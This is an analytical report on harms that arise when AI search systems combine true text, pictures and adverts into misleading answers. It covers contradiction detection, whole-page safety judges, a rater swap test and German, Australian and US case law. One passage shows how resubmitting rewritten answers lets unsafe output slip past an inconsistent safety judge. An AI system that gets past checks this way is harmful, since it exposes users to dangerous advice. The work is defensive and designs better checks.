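Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built such a test into a system that answers questions from uploaded documents. When a new passage arrives, GPT-4o-mini compares it with similar stored passages. If the model finds a conflict, a person decides which passage to keep. The model detected 67.4% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages (75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required reasoning). The system compares only passages with similar wording, which excludes some contradictory pairs, so in practice it would catch about 59.5%.

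When the researchers uploaded documents with altered facts, the model caught 78.7% of the conflicting pairs it compared. The pairs it missed were typically identical except for one name or number, a difference the model detected but classified as unimportant. In a composite answer, one name or number can be all that distinguishes two people, or an adult dose from a child's. Ordinary software that compares names and numbers would be easy to add.

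The check reduced the share of affected questions for which an altered passage reached the answering model from 85% to 18%. Answers that repeated the altered fact fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. However, the test used a simulated person who resolved every real conflict correctly, and a busy employee might not.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) reports better detection, with an F1 of 88.7% on contradictions researchers had inserted and 83.4% on naturally ambiguous questions. Inserted contradictions tend to be more obvious than real ones, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

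Even a perfect contradiction detector would miss many dangerous pairs. Zahweh and colleagues' second test, which runs when someone asks a question, checks for two values that can't both be true of the same thing at the same time. But two passages that recommend different drugs, one for heart failure and one for depression, don't contradict each other, because both can be good advice. The storage instructions for fresh garlic oil and for dried-herb oil are also both true. A test for pairs of instructions therefore has to check what would happen to someone who followed both. Models have had mixed results predicting this for lists of medicines, and the contradiction studies don't measure it.

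### Judging the page as the user sees it

The judge should receive an image of the finished page, because the layout can change the meaning. It should also receive the parts separately, because the judges that Lv and colleagues tested missed more harm when several pictures were pasted into one image. Original captions and headings would also help. The amount of added material should be limited, because She and colleagues found that extra documents could make a safety classifier less accurate.

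People were rating whole result pages long before models were. *Evaluating Search Systems Using Result Page Context* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2010) describes a method for judging every visible component of a results page in the context of that page, which let the researchers study qualities that are hard to see in isolation, such as repetition between components and whether they fit together. Their shorter paper, *Evaluating Whole-Page Relevance* (2010), defines the goal as how well all the elements and the overall presentation respond to what the user needs. Both papers are about relevance, and a relevant page can still be dangerous, but raters could use the same method to judge harm.

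In the editions up to 2025, Google's published guidelines for its raters centre on two scores, one for the quality of a page and one for how well a result meets the searcher's needs. A rater can score an overview as a single result, but neither score is designed to measure whether the overview, a picture and an advert are safe together.

The checklists that Agnoli and colleagues used are closer to a safety check on a whole answer, although they cover only text. Physicians had written a separate list for each question, which gave points for content that a good answer needs and deducted points for dangerous claims, such as advice to take a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after missing one. GPT-4.1 used these lists to grade the overviews. In a sample of earlier gradings, it had agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other.

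For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained one. Even among overviews that passed a general check for factual errors, 28% contained such a claim. Many of these claims will have been harmful on their own, so the figures don't measure joint harm. But they suggest a judge needs specific questions as well as a general one about safety. A company couldn't have physicians write a list for every search, but it could write one for each common type of danger, such as medicines, wild food, first aid and accusations of crime.

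### Repairing the answer and checking again

When a check fails, the user usually loses least if the system removes a picture or advert. If the fault is in the text, the system can restore a missing condition or delete a sentence. If none of these fixes works, it can show ordinary links instead. Google can evidently withhold an overview at a late stage, since Hu and colleagues found hidden ones.

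A repaired answer has to go through every check that the change could affect, including the judge, because the repair can introduce a new error. Deleting the warning about paracetamol made a safe answer dangerous, and a replacement picture can be as wrong as the first.

The number of attempts needs a limit because judges are inconsistent. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reran its automated check of claims against sources, and 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed. Suppose a judge catches harmful answers with probability $r$, and the system keeps submitting new versions that are still harmful. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ versions gets through is

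$$1 - r^k.$$

GPT-5.4's recall on Lv and colleagues' test was 75.6%, so the chance that an unsafe answer passes the check is about 24% for one version. The chance that at least one of three unsafe versions passes is about 57%, if the misses are independent. A system that rewrites an answer until it passes would therefore undo much of the protection. Allowing one repair and then falling back on a version with fewer parts would be safer.

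### The wrong mushroom again

In the constructed example, an unlabelled photograph of a destroying angel appears above text that calls the field mushroom edible. Requiring the picture to come from the same page as the passage would probably prevent this. But if the assistant took both from the magazine article about lookalikes, that rule would still allow the wrong photograph. The assistant would then have to keep the caption, "*Amanita virosa*", so that later checks could use it, even if the reader learns nothing from it.

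Comparing the statements with their sources reveals no errors, because everything in the passage is true and about the right species. The pair test then compares the photograph's caption with the name in the passage, *Agaricus campestris*, and detects a mismatch, which requires no knowledge of fungi. Without the caption, a model would have to identify the mushroom from the photograph alone.

The joint judge receives the question, the page and the caption. Using its list for wild food, it checks whether every picture beside advice on eating shows the species in the advice, so it should reject the answer too. A judge that considers the whole page might also flag the advert for a foraging basket, because it encourages the reader to forage using the picture.

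The assistant now replaces the photograph with a captioned one of a field mushroom and runs the checks again. The answer passes the pair test, but the judge may flag that it doesn't mention deadly lookalikes. The assistant could put the first photograph back with the caption "Deadly lookalike: do not eat", but this would be a second repair, and a narrow phone screen might cut off the caption. Because only one repair is allowed, the assistant drops the pictures and the advert and submits the passage alone for a last check. If the passage also fails, the assistant gives the user links instead.

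### What gets in the way

The most obvious obstacle is delay. Notes for passages and labels for pictures can be prepared in advance, but the finished answer can be checked only after someone asks a question. In Zahweh and colleagues' system, a single call to a language model that ranked 20 passages took a median of 1.6 seconds. Models can check many statements and pairs at the same time, but the judge has to wait for the finished page, and a repair requires another round. At 1.6 seconds per round, three rounds would take about five seconds. Faster models would help, as would sending only doubtful cases to the slow ones. But Hobbs and Hinson's two fast models settled only 20% of claims without the slower one, although they were right on 98.7% of those.

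Many assistants show text while the model is still writing it, so a user may read a dangerous part before the check begins. A company could hold back the whole answer for sensitive questions and release other answers a paragraph at a time. However, a paragraph that passes on its own may need a condition that appears in the next one. The company can hold back pictures and product suggestions until the text is complete.

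A finished answer may be only partly visible. Google shortens long overviews by default, so Xu and colleagues' crawler had to click "Show more" to get the full text. Many people don't read a warning that appears below that button. The judge should therefore be given the shortened version as well as the full one, preferably in the phone layout too.

Adverts can arrive after everything else, from a system the answering model has no contact with. Xu and colleagues found Google's own adverts on pages with overviews, in some cases above the overview. The page could keep the advert's space empty until a pair test has compared the advert with the answer. A test that took too long would lose the company money but have little effect on users.

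Linked pages can change after a check. A stored answer about a medicine may cite a page that later reports a recall, and criminals may break into a site that was safe when it was checked. The company can keep a copy of each cited page, periodically compare it with the live page, and rerun the checks when something important has changed. For subjects where information changes quickly, it may be better not to reuse stored answers.

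The check has to come after personalisation, because the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. The judge also needs the relevant earlier messages, such as a mention of pregnancy before a question about a herbal remedy. Outside auditors rarely see personalised answers. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser for every search, and Agnoli and colleagues sent each question through a service with fixed American settings.

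Every checking step also adds false alarms, and users who keep getting links where they expected an answer may turn to an assistant with fewer checks. So when one part of an answer fails a check, the system should usually remove only that part. These obstacles limit how much checking each answer can get, but they don't make checking impossible, and a Munich court has treated it as feasible.

### The swap test

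An operator or auditor can measure joint harm directly by keeping the text the same, replacing one other part and comparing the harm ratings. Let $H(t, p)$ be the share of raters who consider an answer with text $t$ and picture $p$ harmful. Replacing $p$ with $p'$ changes the rating by

$$\Delta = H(t, p') - H(t, p).$$

Raters should also see each part alone. If they consider the new picture harmful by itself, $\Delta$ partly measures an ordinary bad part.

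A fuller version crosses two texts with two pictures. Suppose raters gave these results for the mushrooms:

| Picture | Passage: field mushroom is edible | Passage: destroying angel is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 4% harmful | 70% harmful |
| Destroying angel | 92% harmful | 6% harmful |

The two mismatched answers average 81% and the two matched ones 5%, so the mismatch adds 76 percentage points. If one picture were alarming on its own, it would raise the rating by about the same amount beside either passage, and the two averages would be nearly equal. The same design works for phone numbers, adverts and links.

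An operator can swap in the part that its system ranked second, since users might see that part after a small change in the ranking. An outside auditor can save a real results page and edit the copy. Both should also have the unchanged page rated twice. If the two ratings differ 12% of the time, and ratings differ 15% of the time after a swap, the swap may have had almost no effect. The sample also has to be fairly large, since harmful swaps may be rare.

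*Who Verifies the Tools?* used a similar test. It kept a false answer the same and changed only the wording of the tool output that the checking models saw. For three kinds of problem, the models accepted the false answer in all 90 trials with misleading wording and in none of the 90 with clear wording. Clear wording was not enough for a fourth kind, concerning where information came from, where acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 trials to 14.

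Google's public accounts of its overviews don't include results from a swap test, and neither do OpenAI's public accounts of its adverts. Facebook used similar swaps to build its collection of hateful memes, but it did so to test models that detect hate in users' posts, not to measure the safety of answers a company had assembled itself.

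## Who is legally responsible for the assembled answer

Someone defamed by a composite answer may find that none of its sources did anything unlawful. Suppose one page accurately warns that firm X tricks customers into subscriptions, and another accurately lists the magazines that firm Y sells. If an overview combines them and says that Y tricks its customers, Y can sue only the company that produced the overview, because neither page accused Y of anything. Search companies usually reply that they only display what others have written, a defense that has protected them for many years.

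### The Munich judgment

The Munich Regional Court I rejected that argument on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When people typed the name of the claimants' online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam").

On 20 January 2026, a search with that word produced an overview that began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. A second search on 26 January produced a similar overview, which also said that the shop cited phone calls that had never happened and billed people for services such as directory entries.

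Some of this came from information about other firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers, and the court found that the accusation about phone calls was recognisably based on it. The court also found that no linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused the publishers of frequently changing names (paragraph 35). SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) calls the added connections hallucinations. But the model took the accusation about phone calls from a warning about one business and attached it to another, so if the warning was accurate about its real target, this part of the case is joint harm.

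A later overview for the same search included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so Google's system could evidently distinguish the firms.

German law distinguishes a person who directly violates someone's rights from one who only contributes. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as contributors, so they had to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct violator because the overview used its own words and structure and, above all, made claims that were in none of its sources. The court held Google responsible for the result because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. An injunction of this kind doesn't require proof of fault.

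The 2018 decision rested partly on the idea that a search engine can't investigate millions of strangers' websites. The Munich court replied in paragraph 39 that Google can check an overview, at least by comparing it with its source pages. The court left open whether the duty to check starts only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

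Checking after a complaint is much easier than checking every answer, because harmful answers should be far more common among complaints. If half the complaints were justified and a judge performed as well as GPT-5.4 did on sets of pictures, about 92% of its flags would be right:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.756}{0.5 \times 0.756 + 0.5 \times 0.0627} \approx 0.92.$$

A program that compared only the words would still have approved the overview, because the accusation about phone calls was in the law firm's article.

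According to paragraph 46, requiring Google to act only on obvious violations would leave a gap in protection. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations, so nobody would be responsible for a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove.

### Google's defence and the claims that failed

Google argued that users can see from the links that an overview summarises other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this in paragraph 43. German press law protects people against a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many readers see only the front page. The court considered an overview to be similar, since it is complete in itself and nothing in this one indicated that it might be unreliable. The court added that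 the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

Google also pointed to bad customer reviews of the publishers. Reviewers complained of poor service and undelivered subscriptions, but not of being tricked into subscribing, and the court didn't accept anonymous reviews as evidence that the accusations were true. Google said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support this. Finally, it argued that the disputed text no longer appeared. The court replied that the text could return, and that Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent that.

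Two of the publishers' claims failed. The first concerned a statement that they worked with a particular debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The second concerned a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way, but neither overview contained those words. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, and under German law a court can prohibit an implied statement only if it is a factual claim that readers are bound to infer.

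The second failure could matter more for joint harm than the publishers' victory, because the connection between a text and the photograph or advert beside it is only implied. Hristo Georgiev could probably have met the German test, because readers would plainly take a portrait beside a murderer's biography to show the murderer. A claim over an advert for slug pellets beside advice about dogs might fail, since readers could reasonably see the advert as just an advert.

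The ruling is an interim injunction, so it prohibits the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, but awards no damages. So reports that Google told Reuters in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. On 9 July, Becker and Hill (2026), in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*, still described the appeal as planned. They doubt that any company can fully control such a system's output, and expect search companies to rely more on disclaimers.

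### Perfume in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II rejected a perfume company's application against the same features (52 O 62/26 eV). The company objected to overviews and AI Mode answers that named its scents and listed cheaper imitations. The court found that Google had not used the trade marks in the legal sense, because Google neither controlled how they appeared nor made them part of its own commercial communication (LG Berlin II, 2026). It also rejected the unfair competition claim, because a search engine and a perfume seller aren't competitors.

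Both courts ask whether an ordinary user would think Google had made the content its own, but they reach different answers. The Berlin court considered that users recognise an overview as a new format for search results and don't expect Google to create content, so Google doesn't need to distance itself from the text. It also held that Google has no decisive influence on what the text says, because that depends on what other people have published. The Munich court considered the overview to be Google's own statement and held that only Google has influence over the AI and its algorithms.

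Lawyers disagree about how serious the conflict is. SKW Schwarz says the decisions don't necessarily contradict each other, since the Berlin texts largely stayed within the search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes markedly different views of a search engine's role and favors the Berlin court's, partly because the alternative could make companies remove too much. The outcomes are compatible because the perfume company wasn't complaining about a false connection between two sources, and it told the court that its case didn't depend on Google's failure to act after a warning. But the courts' statements about Google's influence are hard to reconcile, and a higher court may have to choose between them.

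In the Berlin case, adverts for the perfumes and their imitations appeared directly above the overview for some searches. The court treated the adverts as separate from the text and held that they didn't change the result. Google had argued that the alleged violation consisted of the interplay between the query, the overview, the boxes of links and the linked pages, so an injunction would have to specify all of them. The court found this unnecessary, because the claimant wanted its brand names removed whatever the source. But Google's description of its own product is a good argument for checking the whole answer.

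### Two professors in Aachen

The Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich court on 24 September 2026 (8 O 268/26). *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June. In August a colleague told him about a search that combined his name with the German word for suspension from duties. Google's AI Mode replied that he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned another former professor.

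The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google said it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter didn't help either. The court then prohibited three versions of the text, again in urgent proceedings. It said Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This is optimistic, since the system had just made the mistake, but the doctor's letter did contain information it may have lacked. Checking that the two men's professions matched would not have prevented the error, since both had been professors.

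Other German courts have considered related questions. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and a May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm under unfair competition law. He sees the courts converging on liability, though his list leaves out Berlin. The Hamm court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the case may produce that court's first ruling on the issue.

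### Pictures among murderers

Defamation law dealt with meanings created by combining material long before AI. In *Trkulja v. Google* (2018), the High Court of Australia considered pages of search results that mixed pictures and text. Image searches for phrases such as "Melbourne criminal underworld photos" showed Milorad Trkulja, who had survived a shooting in a Melbourne restaurant, among notorious criminals. He argued that this made him look like one of them.

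A lower court had stopped Trkulja's case, reasoning partly that the results also showed people who obviously weren't Melbourne criminals, including Marlon Brando, so no reasonable user would assume that everyone pictured was one. The High Court unanimously disagreed and held that at least some of the results could suggest that Trkulja was associated with the underworld. Most users can rule out Brando because they know he is a film star, but that doesn't help them rule out a man they don't recognise.

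The photograph of Trkulja was harmless by itself, and the search phrase didn't mention him. As in the mushroom example, the meaning came from the question and the arrangement. The High Court let his claim go ahead but didn't rule on whether Google had defamed him. In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), it held that Google doesn't publish a newspaper article merely by linking to it. An Australian claimant is therefore in a stronger position if the harm appears on the results page.

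American courts recognise *defamation by juxtaposition*, a form of defamation by implication. A publisher can be liable for arranging true facts so that they imply a false and damaging connection, or for creating that implication by leaving facts out. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper reported that a woman had shot Mrs Nichols after finding her own husband with Mrs Nichols at the Nichols home. This was true, but the report omitted that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were there too. The Supreme Court of Tennessee held that the accuracy of the individual statements was no defence if the report as a whole falsely suggested an affair.

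*Clark v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1982) is closer to the case of an answer that shows a picture in the wrong context. A television documentary about street prostitution included genuine footage of Ruby Clark, who was just walking down the street. The commentary didn't name her, but a federal appeals court let her case continue because viewers could have taken her for a prostitute.

The doctrine may be harder to apply to software. Some courts, following *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993), require the publication to suggest that its author intended or endorsed the implication. A component that matches pictures to names has no such intent. A claimant could answer that the test concerns what the finished page suggests, and that a panel with one name and one portrait clearly suggests endorsement of the connection. American claimants must also normally prove at least negligence to get damages,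 which would be easier after a complaint has been ignored than when an answer first appears.

### Two men called Battle

*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in Maryland in 2023, looked like a good test of these rules. Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, ran an education business as "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the Portland Seven, a group that tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the complaint, Bing described the first man's career accurately, then added "However" and gave the second man's 18-year sentence for seditious conspiracy.

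Each half was true of a different man, but a reader would conclude that an aerospace teacher had pleaded guilty to waging war on the United States. The word "However" implies that both halves are about the same man, so it is hard to describe the text as two search results that happened to be next to each other.

In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration because Microsoft argued that Battle had agreed to arbitration in its terms of service. The court therefore never decided whether Bing's answer defamed Battle or whether Section 230 protected it. Ashley MacIsaac's Canadian case against Google also ended without a ruling on the merits.

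### Does Section 230 protect the joining?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The service loses this protection for content that it helped to create or develop. This rule is hard to apply to a composite answer because other people provided all the parts, but the service combined them.

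The best argument for protection is the wording of the law, whose definition of covered services includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", as well as organise, reorganise and translate it. Assembling an answer from retrieved pages fits that description fairly well. Courts have also protected companies whose software changed the form of other people's material. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), an appeals court held that Google was not liable for turning fraudulent locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map.

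*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is closer still. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google extract that placed the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The words came from a different case listed on the same page. Google's software had cut the page so that the end of one entry ran into the start of the next, causing joint harm or something very close to it. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only displayed and automatically shortened someone else's text, so O'Kroley had no remedy against the company.

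The best argument against protecting the service is that no one else supplied the harmful information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), an appeals court held that a service becomes responsible for content when it materially contributes to what makes that content unlawful. In a case of joint harm, the parts were lawful, so whoever combined them contributed everything unlawful. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), another appeals court refused to protect a company that, according to the claimants, replaced details in criminal records with its own misleading summaries. That court's decisions bind the federal court where Battle sued.

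The same appeals court protected Facebook's ranking of users' posts in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), reasoning that arranging other people's content is ordinary publishing. Together with *Henderson*, this suggests that a company is safer placing parts side by side than rewriting them. Georgiev would then have a weaker case than Battle, although the pages harmed them in much the same way. But the Third Circuit read the protection more narrowly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) and treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech, so the law isn't settled even for parts placed side by side.

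None of these decisions concerned an answer written by a language model. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can generate content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and that Section 230 would not protect such content. The court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The argument against protection seems stronger for rewritten answers like Bing's, because Microsoft added the word "However" and the accusation depended on it.

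A claimant can lose even without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that the system makes mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. The Munich court gave much less weight to what users know about AI, but the overview in that case carried no warning of its own.

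A reader who ate the wrong mushroom would need a claim other than defamation, and *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) suggests it would be hard to win. Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became critically ill and needed liver transplants. An appeals court held that product liability law doesn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the publisher had neither written nor edited the book, whereas the assistant in the mushroom example chose the photograph, put it above the passage and removed the label that named the species.
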